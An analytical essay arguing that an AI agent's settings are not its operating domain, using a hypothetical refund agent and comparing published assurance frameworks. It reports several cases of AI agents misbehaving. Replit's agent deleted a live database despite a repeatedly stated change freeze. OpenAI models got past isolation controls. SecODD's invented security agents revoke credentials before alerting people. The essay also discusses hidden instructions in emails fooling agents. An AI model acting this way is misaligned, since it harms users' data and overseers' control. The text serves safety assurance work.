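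Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In these terms, taking the refund tool away from the retailer's agent would reduce its agency, and making it ask before each refund would reduce its autonomy.

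Zheng and colleagues criticise the five levels for lacking an explicit way to assess an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it a certain level. That is a fair criticism of the levels as a tool for approving agents. But Feng and colleagues' scheme is more useful for recording an agent's conditions, because it gives the environment its own heading.

The three are distinct concepts, but they aren't independent in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent can operate. Each certificate holds for a given set of technical specifications and operational environment. Adding a tool that can change a database might invalidate it, and so might moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, even if the model and tools stay the same.

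The paper's method for measuring autonomy also seems to reintroduce capability. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes a threshold. The amount of help at that point determines the level. A weak agent needs more help than a strong one, so the level reflects ability as well as design, and it would presumably also change with the tasks.

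One level per agent is also rather coarse for the retailer. If its agent pays claims of up to $200 by itself and asks a person about larger ones, the agent's user is an approver for claims on fridges and little more than an observer for claims on kettles.

### Asking a person above $200

In the original set-up, the refund tool rejected any amount above $200. The rule "ask a person above $200" replaces the rejection with a request for approval. This rule is configuration, because the retailer writes it and the harness enforces it. The availability of a competent person to answer is an environment attribute, because it can change overnight while the configuration stays the same.

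A carmaker can leave the driver out of the ODD because the levels of driving automation already cover human oversight, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes. If an agent's specification doesn't cover human oversight elsewhere, it needs to list the approver among the operating conditions. Otherwise, the claim that the agent works will depend on someone the specification never mentions.

Suppose the reviewer answers half of the requests in time and catches nine in ten of the bad claims among them. If the harness treats silence as a refusal, the retailer pays only the bad claims she reviews and misses, which are 5% of those above $200 (0.5 × 0.1). If the harness treats silence as approval, the retailer also pays the half she doesn't answer in time, for a total of 55%. This setting matters far more here than the wording of the rule. However, refusing by default leaves half of the honest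 customers with broken fridges without a refund until somebody looks at their claims.

If the reviewer is tired and spots only one bad claim in ten, the retailer pays 45% of the bad claims, even when an unanswered request counts as a refusal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls this problem "meaningless rubber stamping" and lists it among the open questions for agents whose users act as approvers. It adds that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do something risky may be about as risky as one that needs none.

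The paper also leaves open how an agent can know when to ask. The refund agent doesn't have to judge this, because the harness can compare an amount with 200 without the model. If the rule were "ask a person before consequential refunds", the model would have to judge which refunds are consequential, and it could judge well for kettles and poorly for gift cards. The rule would still be configuration, but whether it worked would depend on the agent's reliability as well as the reviewer's.

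The approver may be another AI agent, since Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be one. An approving agent is available at any hour and doesn't get tired, but it has its own configuration and operating conditions, and a hidden instruction that fools the refund agent may fool it too.

The reviewer is part of the agent's environment, as the order records are, even though the retailer hires, trains and schedules her. The retailer can't set how carefully she reads her fiftieth request, but it can measure this by adding claims it knows to be bad to her queue and counting how many she rejects.

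## The argument that a configuration is not a domain

On a night when the reviewer is off sick, the refund agent has the same model, tools and limits as the day before, but nobody answers its requests for approval. If the retailer has shown only that the agent works with a reviewer on duty, the agent is now outside the conditions in which it works, although nobody has touched its settings. This suggests a short argument:

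1. An operating domain is a set of conditions.
2. A system can be inside its domain at one moment and outside it the next, while staying the same system.
3. Normal operation cannot take an agent outside its own settings.
4. So an agent's settings cannot be its operating domain.

If the settings were the domain, the second premise would imply that the agent can leave its settings during normal operation, which contradicts the third premise.

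The second premise has an exception. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws a system's domain as a region inside the set of everything the system could experience. For a vehicle at level 5 of driving automation, the region fills the whole set, so the vehicle can't leave it. The premise therefore holds only for domains that exclude something the system could experience. The exception doesn't help the retailer, which has tested its agent on only some kinds of claim.

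Models don't always follow their instructions, but this doesn't make the third premise false. If the retailer tells the agent not to refund gift cards and it refunds one anyway, the agent still has the instruction, just as a speeding driver is still subject to the speed limit. Sandbox escapes are a stronger objection. When OpenAI's models got past isolation controls in July 2026, they crossed a boundary that their settings were supposed to impose, so the premise covers only normal operation. The retailer should have an alarm for such breaches, but it wouldn't detect changes outside the configuration, such as the reviewer's illness.

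### Domain as authorised scope

A critic could reject the first premise and use "domain" for whatever an organisation has authorised its agent to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) defines an agent's authority as its permissions, and its operational context as the workflow, users, systems, classes of data and jurisdictions in which it acts. In everyday English, "domain" could mean either the authority or the operational context.

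The objection is correct as a point about the word "domain". Someone who defines it as authorised scope and uses it consistently has made no mistake. But this is a small concession, because the auditor still needs to know the conditions in which the agent works, whatever heading they are listed under.

Authorised scope also differs from the settings. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of invented agents, each with an organisational policy, a role policy, a system prompt and a set of tools. In some of them, the configuration leaves out constraints that the policies impose. The refund agent's retailer could easily have a policy that allows refunds only on a customer's own orders, but no setting that enforces it. If the agent then refunded a man for his neighbour's fridge, it would be outside its authorised scope even though its settings hadn't changed.

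The retailer also can't extend the agent's configuration and its domain in the same way. A finance manager can authorise refunds on gift-card orders by signing a form, but if the agent decides 62% of those claims correctly, her signature won't make it more accurate.

### Reach, Meet and D

Some notation makes the rest of the argument easier to check:

- c is a configuration.
- Reach(c) is the set of situations that an agent with configuration c can get into.
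- Meet is the set of situations that the deployment presents.
- D(c) is the set of situations that the developers designed the agent with configuration c to handle, and have shown that it handles. This is its operating domain.

The requirement on a deployment is

Reach(c) ∩ Meet ⊆ D(c).

In words, if the agent can get into a situation and the deployment presents it, the situation has to be in the agent's domain.

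HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a framework for the UK Department for Transport, has a stricter rule for low-speed automated vehicles, which is that the design domain must cover at least the whole target operating domain (Meet ⊆ D(c) in this notation). The looser rule suits software agents because an agent that can't open attachments doesn't need to handle them. A car has less use for this exception because it is exposed to rain regardless of its equipment.

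Unlike SAE International's definition of an ODD, D(c) requires evidence as well as design. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it by design, but the detector may not have learned the sign from only a few training images. D(c) excludes both signs until somebody shows that the detector recognises them.

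A system can "handle" a condition without carrying on as normal. HORIBA MIRA would let a manufacturer put heavy snow outside the domain, because the vehicle has to detect snow but doesn't need to take emergency action. But if a vehicle might meet an e-scooter on a university campus, e-scooters must be inside the domain, even if all the vehicle does is slow down. An email with a hidden instruction is more like the e-scooter, because the agent has to respond safely as soon as it reads the email. So the retailer has to show that the agent ignores the instruction or passes the email to a clerk, and can't just declare such emails out of scope.

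D(c) is the domain of a particular configuration c. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes that an ODD "alters with every alteration in sensor setup or system design decision". Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes updating a vehicle's ODD while it drives, according to what the vehicle can still do after a failure. For agents, the most common configuration change may be a new model. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, contracts can keep their structure when the model changes, but new runs are needed to estimate how often the agent meets them.

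This dependence explains why vehicle ODDs include the vehicle's own speed, though it is an awkward entry. A critic could ask why an agent's settings don't belong in its domain if a car's do.

ISO's rule for rain, with its two speed caps, can be read as describing two configurations. With a cap of 70 km/h, D(c) contains only dry roads, and with a cap of 40 km/h, it also contains roads in light rain. Listing the permitted pairs of speed and rainfall gives the same information as listing the domain for each cap. The objection therefore shows that a description of a domain can mention settings if it pairs them with conditions. It doesn't justify listing settings alone, since a car with a cap of 70 km/h still leaves its domain when the rain starts.

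### Two errors

Suppose the retailer's specification has the entry "Operating domain: order lookup, refunds up to $200, email". The retailer has put c, a list of settings, where D(c), a set of situations, should be. Because these are different kinds of thing, no amount of testing could make the entry correct.

The retailer might reply that the agent works in every situation those tools let it reach. That is at least the right kind of answer, because it is about situations. But it assumes that Reach(c) equals D(c), which is a factual claim and could be false. It might be true of an agent that sorts three files on a sealed computer, because a tester could try nearly everything that can happen there, but it would be surprising for an agent with an email address.

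An auditor can spot the first error by reading the specification, but has to compare it with the test records to find the second.

A list of settings gives little information about operating conditions, as the rules for reading a vehicle's ODD show. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that omits road types allows all of them. The retailer's entry omits reviewers, databases and who sends the email, so on this reading the retailer is claiming that the agent works with any of them, which turns the first error into the second. Under a restrictive default, the same omissions would mean that the agent isn't cleared to work anywhere, and the retailer presumably intended neither result.

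### Twelve situations

The refund agent's order-lookup tool may be connected to the test database or the live one. Claims may come from customers or from other companies' agents. A claim may have no attachment, an attachment that the customer wrote, or one that somebody else wrote, such as a courier's report. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 situations, and the deployment may present all of them. (The engineers switch to the test database during upgrades and sometimes forget to close the inbox.)

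Suppose the retailer tested the agent on both databases, but only with claims from customers that had either no attachment or the customer's own text attached. Each cell in the table below covers both databases.

| Attachment | Claim from a customer | Claim from another company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 situations, tested | 2 situations, untested |
| The customer's own text | 2 situations, tested | 2 situations, untested |
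| Somebody else's text | 2 situations, untested | 2 situations, untested |

If the agent passed its tests, D(c) contains 4 situations. The other 8 are in both Reach(c) and Meet but not in D(c), so the deployment fails the requirement.

The example has only twelve combinations because it divides each condition into two or three kinds. Every further yes-or-no condition, such as whether the order involved a gift card, doubles the number, and ten such conditions would bring it to 12,288. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation and asks that tests cover all the essential ones. Carmakers already use classification trees, which split conditions into branches much as this table does, but the paper argues that a complex ODD needs something more general.

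Filling the gaps by reasoning from neighbouring cells is risky. Christensen and colleagues warn against a geometric version of this, in which engineers draw the smallest convex shape around their data points and call it the domain, because the shape may include regions where the system doesn't work. Their own method gives each data point a surrounding area in which membership of the domain fades with distance. This could suit refund amounts, since a system that handles $80 and $90 probably handles $85. The distance between a customer and another company's agent seems harder to define.

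The count also doesn't show how many claims are affected. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, recommend recording how often a vehicle should expect to meet each thing in scope, including rare ones such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Suppose 95% of the retailer's claims come from customers and, whoever sends them, 90% of claims have no attachment from somebody else. The tested situations then account for 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of claims. Two-thirds of the situations are untested, but only about one claim in seven falls into them. This is limited reassurance for the retailer, because a dishonest sender can choose which kind of claim to send.

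### Settings as a fence

If the retailer stopped the agent from opening attachments, only the 4 situations in the first row of the table could still occur. The agent has passed tests in 2 of them. The other 2 are uncovered and could still occur because other companies' agents can write in without attaching anything.

This assumes that the old results still apply to the new configuration. They probably do for claims that never had an attachment, although the retailer should check again if it also rewrites the instructions. A drawback of the change is that customers can no longer send a photograph of a broken kettle.

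Defenders of settings can fairly point out that carmakers also set boundaries in software. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the software keeps the vehicle from crossing, and HORIBA MIRA asks for the target operating domain to name the specific routes or geofenced areas. An agent's tool list seems able to limit the agent in a similar way.

A configuration can limit an agent's domain, up to a point. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, notes that agents have limited direct impact if their tools only let them observe. Some of the tools serve a single country, such as trading tools for Cyprus, and an agent that could act only through one of those would have something very like a geofence.

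A geofence controls where a car goes, but not whether the road there is icy. Similarly, the agent without attachments still doesn't control who writes to it. The objection does show that settings determine Reach(c), so the retailer can meet the requirement partly by restricting the agent instead of testing it. For a narrow enough agent, restrictions might exclude most situations, and the retailer could test all the rest. Reach(c) would then lie inside D(c), but the retailer would know that only from the tests.

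### Moving the boundary

Another objection is that c depends on where we choose to draw the line around the agent, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues. If that line is a convention, the difference between a configuration and a domain may be one too.

Suppose the retailer could set the refund cap at either $200 or $500. Treating the cap as part of the configuration gives two configurations with 12 situations each, while treating it as part of the environment gives one configuration with 24 situations. Either way, there are 24 combinations, and the retailer has tested 4 of them, all at $200. The other 20 remain untested however the cap is classified.

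Shakeri makes a similar choice when he describes positions on a road, which he can measure from the vehicle or from the road. He calls the choice of frame arbitrary, but a pedestrian in front of the car is in equal danger whichever frame he uses.

The objection does succeed against the broad conclusion that a configuration setting can never be part of an operating domain. A company that supplies only the model could properly include "no more than ten tools" in the model's domain, because its customers choose the tools. The argument therefore rules out only using a system's own settings as its domain.

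### Noticing an exit

An automated vehicle has to notice when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). *Operational Design Domain*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, calls this departure an "ODD-exit event". *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a system that estimates the probability that the vehicle will be outside its ODD a few moments later. The system issues a standard warning when that probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning when it exceeds a higher one.

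If the domain is the agent's own settings, that probability is always zero in normal operation. Changed conditions would never give the refund agent a reason to stop and call a clerk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats a claim about a domain as false if the agent carries on after leaving it. Nobody could refute the retailer's claim that way, so an auditor could not tell what the claim rules out.

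The best practical argument for settings is that the harness can enforce them, while the agent often can't observe its conditions. The harness can check every refund against a $200 limit, but it may have no way to tell whether a person or another company's agent wrote an email. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft using cameras, describes a related difficulty. Engineers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the conditions, although they can still set limits on things such as position, speed and weather for the whole system.

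An imperfect check can still be useful. Of 1,000 claims, suppose 50 come from other companies' agents, and a detector flags 40 of these and 38 of the 950 from customers. The clerk gets 78 extra claims to read, and 10 claims from agents go undetected instead of 50. The retailer has to decide how many customers it is willing to delay. Christensen and colleagues include a similar decision in their method, which sets the threshold for domain membership using a stated limit on how often it may wrongly exclude conditions that belong inside.

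The retailer could also require senders to log in, using a setting to make a condition easier to observe. Or it could test the agent on claims from other agents until it no longer matters much who wrote the email. If none of this is possible, and nobody can check the condition even afterwards, writing it down won't help the agent decide when to stop. To that extent the objection succeeds, and it is a good reason to give enforceable limits a prominent place in a specification. However, an auditor still can't tell from a $200 cap who has been writing to the agent.

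### New places and a changing world

HORIBA MIRA would not allow a manufacturer to test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then have it approved for a route in Milton Keynes. Even small differences, such as a structure that blocks the line of sight, could change how the vehicle behaves. A manufacturer may design for a generic domain that fits several places, but it must still do a significant share of its testing on the actual route.

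The retailer's sister company, which sells garden furniture, uses a copy of the refund agent with identical settings. If those settings were the agent's domain, the copy would be inside that domain on its first day, and the retailer's test results would seem to apply. But a garden table may arrive in four parcels, and the company may have to collect it before paying a refund. The retailer's tests on kettles cover little of this. Some of the results may well carry over, and the sister company could find out which by running the agent on a sample of its own old claims, but a specification that lists only settings gives it no reason to do so.

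Conditions can also change while the agent stays in one place. Hodge and colleagues review systems whose environments change over their lifetimes, so the systems have to keep checking that they meet their requirements and record any violations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* distinguishes environmental drift, in which real conditions move away from the certified domain, from generative drift, in which the model's randomness produces plans of a kind nobody has seen before. Both can happen while the configuration stays the same.

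A retailer that treats settings as the domain will review its agent when somebody edits a setting, and it should, because D(c) depends on c. But suppose a consumer app launches in March and starts filing refund claims for its members, raising the share of the retailer's claims that come from other companies' agents from 5% to 40%. The share of claims in tested situations falls from about 86% to 54%, but the retailer doesn't review its agent because no settings changed.

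## How published frameworks for AI draw the line

A published framework might have helped the retailer notice the consumer app, depending on which one it used. Six frameworks for limiting AI systems define those limits quite differently. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, from March 2023, uses GPT-3, Bard and Stable Diffusion as examples of general models. The other five date from 2026 and concern agents. *SecODD* is for agents that defend networks, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* uses a care robot as its example.

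The remaining three frameworks help organisations decide what to authorise an agent to do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" for companies in regulated industries. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) defines an "Agent Operating Envelope" as one step in planning a deployment. The World Economic Forum offers a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile.

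The table below sorts the headings, treating the configured agent as the system. Permissions count as relations, and the last column holds tasks, rules, values and records. Broad headings appear in more than one column.

| Framework | Environment | Configuration | Relation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* | Users, protected characteristics, input data, money and staff | Model parameters, source code, tooling | None | Application area |
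| *SecODD* | Asset classes, time windows, data sensitivity | None | Permitted responses | None |
| Tuan and Sanyal | None | Autonomy level | Permission boundary | Domain scope, safety properties, governance constraints |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Accounts, data, counterparties | Tools, resource limits, duration of the mandate | Permitted and prohibited actions, approvals | None |
| *A Three-Layer Architecture* | Physical surroundings, visibility, working sensors, time of day, occupancy | None | Access restrictions, authorisation regimes | Privacy and social norms |
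| World Economic Forum | Users, systems, data classes, jurisdictions | Controls | Authority | Purpose, evidence, monitoring records, sign-offs |

### A taxonomy for finding hazards

Khlaaf illustrates an ODD with roads and weather, which are both conditions, but her taxonomy for AI systems is broader. Its "vector" category, the ways harm can enter a system or spread from it, includes the model's parameters and source code. Its "assets", the things an organisation has to protect, include tooling and components of the AI system itself.

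Those entries make sense in a hazard table, where Khlaaf uses the categories as columns. They make little sense as operating conditions, since a system in normal operation can't leave its own source code. An assessor goes through the combinations in the table and asks what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a calculation error in a car's planning software produces a value that is not a number. That value is passed on to the speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. The assessor records "source code" under vector, and without that column the table would have no place for the cause.

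Her other two entries show that the columns are far from a list of operating conditions. One concerns a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data did not properly represent some groups. Race works much like an operating condition here, because it helps identify the patients for whom nobody has shown that the classifier works. The other concerns a worker who suffers mental distress from labeling hateful text to train a model. That harm happens before anyone deploys the model, so no operating condition could prevent it.

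Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, so her taxonomy lists things that can be harmed. Customers' savings, for example, need protection whether or not they affect how well an agent performs. The taxonomy suits that purpose, and it causes trouble only if a developer copies its five headings into a specification to describe where the system works.

### An envelope with no environment

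An authorisation document has to list actions, because a description of an agent's surroundings does not determine what the agent is allowed to do. At a bank, for example, somebody must decide whether an agent may file a report or approve a loan.

Tuan and Sanyal's example is an agent that looks for signs of money laundering:

- **Permission boundary:** it may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report and escalate a case, but it may not approve loans or execute trades.
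- **Domain scope:** money laundering, identity checks and sanctions.
- **Safety properties:** for example, it must never tell a customer that the bank has reported him for suspicious activity.
- **Governance constraints:** the relevant US regulations and guidance.
- **Autonomy level:** it acts alone within these bounds and escalates when it is uncertain.

The agent complies if every action it takes is inside the permission boundary, concerns a subject in scope and breaks none of the rules. A similar envelope for the refund agent might refer to consumer law, permit refunds of up to $200, limit the agent to returns and forbid it to refund an order twice. It would have no heading for the state of the order database or for who sends the claims.

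Tuan and Sanyal report a case in which a condition of this kind mattered. They ran a screening agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A misconfigured rule for standardising names had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault was in a setting, but it caused errors only when a name had accents. Their simulated tests caught it, which counts in favour of the method, but the envelope has nowhere to record that the tests covered such names.

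Their test generation has the same omission. The algorithm iterates over the regulations, business metrics and permitted actions in a formal description of the industry. It adds cases just above and below numerical thresholds, as well as attacks such as prompt injection. It does not iterate over customer types or record states.

In a pilot with 1,800 test scenarios across four methods, this method covered 48.3% of a list of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method that varied invented personas. This method's advantage over giving a model only the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best result is far below the 95% that Tuan and Sanyal propose as a condition for certifying an agent.

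The coverage score counts regulations, so it can't show whether varying the people would expose other faults. The pilot offers a hint that it might. When run on 25 faults that Tuan and Sanyal planted, the persona-based tests detected 53% on average, and the tests built from the industry description detected 40%. With so few faults, the difference may well be due to chance.

Their verdicts also depend on the mix of tests. An agent that passes at least 95% is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's review, and one below 80% is rejected. The refund agent decides about 98% of claims correctly when 2% involve gift cards, and about 88% when 30% do. It would be approved for deployment if the tests had the first mix, but would need review first if they had the second. The envelope would be identical in both cases, so a reader would have to study the test set to find out what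 the verdict covers.

The resulting certificate applies to one version each of the agent's code, the model and the industry description. Changing any of these voids it, and it also expires after a set time. This is a sound way to track configuration, but when the consumer app starts sending claims to the retailer, all three versions stay the same and the certificate remains valid until it expires.

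### Authority and context under separate headings

Cuneo and colleagues list actions too, but their envelope also names the accounts, data, tools and counterparties to which the actions apply. The retailer could write "refund up to $200 from the payments account, on claims from customers", and claims from the consumer app would clearly fall outside that permission.

A manager could add other companies' agents to the list of counterparties without testing anything. To prevent this, *AI-GRACE* requires three things before deployment, none of which establishes the others: evidence that the technology can support the job, permission under law, contract and policy, and a decision by someone accountable. The evidence has its own part of the record, where each test requirement must state the population, workload and version it applies to. That part is closer to an operating domain than the envelope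 is. A separate scale from 0 to 4 summarises how independently the agent may act, but the envelope takes precedence.

Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional bank's assistant, which explains bills and prepares payments for clients to approve. If the bank wants to add a new source of bills, the source stays outside the envelope until the bank's teams have rechecked where the bills come from, whether they could carry hidden instructions, and how the change affects privacy, suppliers and quality, and have closed any gaps. The teams can reuse the existing evidence about payment approvals if the way payments go through has not changed. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated whether the method improves real decisions.

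The World Economic Forum's profile separates the operating context, the agent's authority and the technical controls that enforce that authority more clearly than the other authorisation documents do, with a section for each. Another section holds the evaluation evidence, which must be tied to a specific system configuration. Each profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so the retailer and its garden-furniture company would need separate profiles even if their agents were identical.

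The weak point is that the completion rules for the context and evidence sections don't require tests to cover the listed context. The context section is complete when the deployment's owner has accepted a description of the workflow, systems, data and jurisdictions. The evidence section is complete when the agent passes its tests and the tests cover the consequential events in the authority section, such as paying money. A retailer could name both customers and other companies' agents as users, test refunds only on claims from customers, and arguably satisfy both rules. A careful team would probably notice the gap, because the Forum also asks for trials that mirror production conditions and include ambiguity, tool failures and attacks.

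The Forum also sorts deployments by who controls the rules between the parties:

- **Level 1:** the agent works inside one organisation's systems.
- **Level 2:** agents from several organisations meet on one platform, whose rules they share.
- **Level 3:** agents interact across organisations and platforms with no central authority.

According to the Forum, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* makes a similar distinction, particularly for settings where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. This distinction adds an attribute of the environment that the other frameworks mostly leave implicit. The refund agent could move from level 1 to something like level 3 when outside agents begin writing to its inbox, even if the retailer changes no settings.

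In the Forum's scheme, when one agent calls on another, the second has only the permissions that both hold, much as the refund agent's limit depended on which clerk was signed in. A single list of permitted actions can't express this unless it includes the conditions under which each action is permitted.

### *SecODD* as a map from conditions to responses

*SecODD* already contains the conditions and the actions, but puts them on an equal footing. It defines the domain as

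ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A is the set of asset classes, T the time windows, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible defensive responses. Each member of the domain is a combination of all four, such as isolating a test machine that holds internal data during normal supervised operation. The first three describe the situation, and the last is something the agent does.

Let X = A × T × D, so that x in X describes a situation without any response. For each situation, define

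f(x) = {p ∈ P : (x, p) ∈ ODD}.

The set f(x) contains the responses the agent may make in situation x. Rewriting the domain as the map f loses no information, because the pair (x, p) belongs to the domain exactly when p is in f(x). For example, if each of the three conditions has two values and there are four responses, there are 8 situations and 32 pairs, so there are 2³² possible domains. There are also 16⁸ = 2³² possible maps, because each map assigns one of 2⁴ = 16 sets of responses to each of the 8 situations.

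*SecODD* includes a sample domain for a company's security team, and much of it already reads this way. One column of the sample gives the effect of each condition on the permitted responses. Part of it, written as a map, would look like this:

| Asset | Time | Data | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-production machine | Normal supervised operation | Internal | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate the machine |
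| Non-production machine | Information about planned changes is missing or stale | Internal | Propose containment for a person to approve |
| Customer-facing service | Normal supervised operation | Internal | Isolate the service if two people approve |
| Non-production machine | Normal supervised operation | Sensitive personal data | Respond only with explicit prior authorisation |

*SecODD* has a separate rule for exceptions, which may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production system if there are signs of severe ransomware and a recent check has shown that the system's software is trustworthy. In the map, the severity of the incident and the age of that check are further parts of x.

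The map from situations to allowed responses can also be read in reverse, to find the situations in which the agent may use a given response. Each response then has its own set of conditions, much as a car's parking and motorway features have separate ODDs. The conditions for sending an alert are wider than those for isolating a machine. The map records only what somebody has allowed, and *SecODD* separately requires evidence from independent tests within the declared domain before a deployment can claim due care.

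The rewriting also helps after an incident. *SecODD* scores how accountable the deploying organisation is for an agent's action. One term of the score is a fixed weight for any action outside the domain, whether the agent should never take that action or took a routine one at the wrong time. With the map, an investigator can check whether any situation would have allowed the response. If so, the problem lies in the conditions or in how the agent read them. If not, the response should have been removed.

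*A Three-Layer Architecture* has something very like this map already. Besides the certified domain, it defines an "autonomy envelope",

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H),

where ŵ is the agent's estimate of the state of the world. L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. All three depend on the conditions, and worse conditions may only tighten them. If the retailer's order database stopped updating, for example, the refund agent could keep looking up orders while losing permission to pay.

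The framework uses "configurations" for four of the domain's five dimensions, meaning the arrangement of the agent's surroundings. It also includes policy in the domain, such as the hospital policy that closes a corridor to robots. A manager can reopen that corridor with a signature, but a corridor too dark for the robot's cameras needs better lighting or new tests. Keeping policy in Π and evidence in the domain would make clear which remedy applies.

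### Two failures on paper

*SecODD* applies its own audit rules to two invented failure scenarios, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure anything about real security teams.

In the first scenario, an agent sees a server renaming large numbers of files, a typical sign of ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account the server's software uses. But the renaming is part of a migration the company had approved, and the quarantine disrupts a service for customers. The audit finds that the logs were complete, people could have intervened in time and the rollback worked, but the domain check fails because the declared domain did not include the migration window. The proposed fixes are to limit the agent to giving advice when information about changes is missing, and to require two independent signs of ransomware before it contains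 anything.

In the second scenario, maintenance work upsets the clocks on a company's systems. Staff log in with one-time codes that depend on accurate time, so many logins fail at once. The agent takes this for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation, locking out legitimate users. The domain check fails because the declared domain did not cover the clock problem. Human oversight also fails, because the agent alerted people only after it had acted.

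In both scenarios, the domain check fails because context about changes or maintenance is missing, not because of the list of responses. The second scenario is weaker evidence for keeping the two separate, since it assumes from the start that the company had given the agent too much power. Its remedy changes both. The agent loses its default right to revoke everyone's credentials, and during maintenance or a clock fault it may only advise or must stop. It could still use milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts.

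The fixes depend on an entry for situations the agent can't identify, but the model may be a poor judge of when that entry applies. *A Three-Layer Architecture* cites a test in which leading models without a dedicated monitor failed to detect about 12% of requests outside their domain, and about 71% of disguised ones. It therefore assumes a purpose-built checker that always gives the same verdict for the same estimate of the conditions. For the refund agent, the harness could apply an entry for claims from unidentified senders, which would let the agent look up the order but leave the payment to a clerk.

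## Target systems, counterparties and content sources

The refund agent's harness can pass a claim to a clerk when it can't identify the sender, but only if somebody has decided that the sender's identity matters. The World Economic Forum's profile includes an agent's users, systems and classes of data, but an entry such as "systems: order database" doesn't specify whether the agent is reading live orders or a test copy with invented ones.

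Target systems, counterparties and content sources account for most of what can change around the refund agent while its settings stay the same. The retailer sets an address or a list, but other people and systems determine what the agent finds there.

| Dimension | Attributes somebody can check | What the retailer sets in the agent | What it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target systems | Live or test; deadline for undoing a change; who else makes changes | Connection address and credential | The system at that address and its records |
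| Counterparties | Logged in or not; person or software; earlier claims | List of permitted senders | Who writes in, and what they want |
| Content sources | Author; who could have edited the text; date of last change | Allowed sites and file types | What the text contains that day |

### One database where a customer expected two

Two databases with identical tables are still separate target systems if changing one leaves the other unchanged. A well-known accident happened because a company thought it had two databases when it had only one.

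Replit's agent builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 it deleted a database that SaaStr, a community for companies that sell online software, was using for an app. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post reproduced by Fortune (2025) that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database", meaning the live one.

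SaaStr's drafts and live app used "the same single database", as SaaStr later put it, though it had assumed they used different ones. Replit's documentation page *Development and production databases* describes this as the older set-up, in which unintended changes during development could affect live apps.

The shared database was only part of the cause. The agent also disobeyed its instructions: SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and had told the agent so eleven times in capital letters. Park uses the term "responsibility gap" for accidents where nobody can tell whether the model reasoned badly or a manager failed to set its limits, and here both seem to have contributed. But if the databases had been separate, the same disobedience would have destroyed only test data.

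Whether a database is "live" can also be unclear. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin later said that the deleted data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. An auditor would learn more from asking who relies on a database than from asking whether it is live.

### Names, addresses and databases

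Replit now gives every app a development database and a live one. Its documentation on telling them apart is a good demonstration of how little an address reveals:

- **One name, two databases.** The code reads its database address from a setting called DATABASE_URL, which has one value while somebody is building the app and another in the published app.
- **One address, many databases.** The built-in connection to the development database uses the same address inside every project, yet each project has its own database.
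- **Two addresses, one database.** A live database can have a direct address and a second one for shared connections, and both lead to the same records.

Replit suggests a check that mostly gets around the problem. The user creates something in the live app, such as a new account, and then looks for it in the database. The retailer could do the same by placing a real order for a kettle and searching for it with the agent's lookup tool. This works as long as nobody has copied the live records into the test database since the order was placed.

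Although the retailer's own engineers decide which database is at the address, "live or test" is only sometimes a configuration setting. If the test and live databases have separate addresses that never change, the address in the agent's settings determines which one the agent uses, and a switch appears in the log of configuration changes. The refund agent's engineers instead redirect a single address during upgrades without changing the agent, so "live or test" is an environment attribute. The simplest remedy is probably to give the two databases separate addresses.

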